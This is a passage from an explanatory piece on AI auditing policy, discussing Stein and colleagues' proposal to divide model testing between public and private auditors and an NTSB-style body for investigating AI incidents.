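
Stein and colleagues propose splitting the work between public and private auditors. Public bodies would run the tests of a model that matter most for public safety, especially those that require access to its internal workings. Private auditors would examine a company's governance and security, and run tests that require only sending a model questions. A public authority would oversee them.

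The proposal is based on how nine other auditing regimes divide their work. Public bodies tended to do more where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were hard to check, the evidence was sensitive, or the industry had a few large companies. In cybersecurity for nuclear power plants, for example, companies' own staff help collect the evidence, while public bodies judge it and check the auditors. The conditions under which public bodies did more fit advanced AI fairly well, though the paper describes AI's level of danger as still unclear.

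One advantage of having the state run the most sensitive tests is that its officials have security clearances. Officials who learn how a model could help someone build a biological weapon must keep it secret by law, and they are also less likely than a rival's engineers to use a developer's trade secrets. The drawback is that a government agency cannot easily hire twenty more people when a new model arrives. The proposal also barely addresses what happens if a government would prefer not to find a fault, perhaps because it wants its own country's companies to win.

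Current practice does not follow this division. METR, a private body, has deeper access at Anthropic than the state institutes are known to have at any developer. Moving that work to a public agency could lose the benefit of METR's experience, at least until the agency built up its own. The nine regimes show who does this work elsewhere, but they don't show how well it is done.

Investigations of incidents could combine the two more easily. The same LessWrong commenter who dismissed the METR and Redwood report wanted AI companies to give investigators the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The board, which investigates American air crashes, can compel evidence and publishes its findings, but it can only recommend changes, which the aviation regulator may impose. It brings in the manufacturer's engineers because they know the aircraft, but it keeps control of the conclusions.

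An AI version could appoint specialists from METR or Redwood and give them legal authority to examine every related incident, including those outside the agreed dates. The European Commission already has a similar power to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Commission would have to choose and pay the experts itself, and make sure they did not depend on the developer inviting them back.
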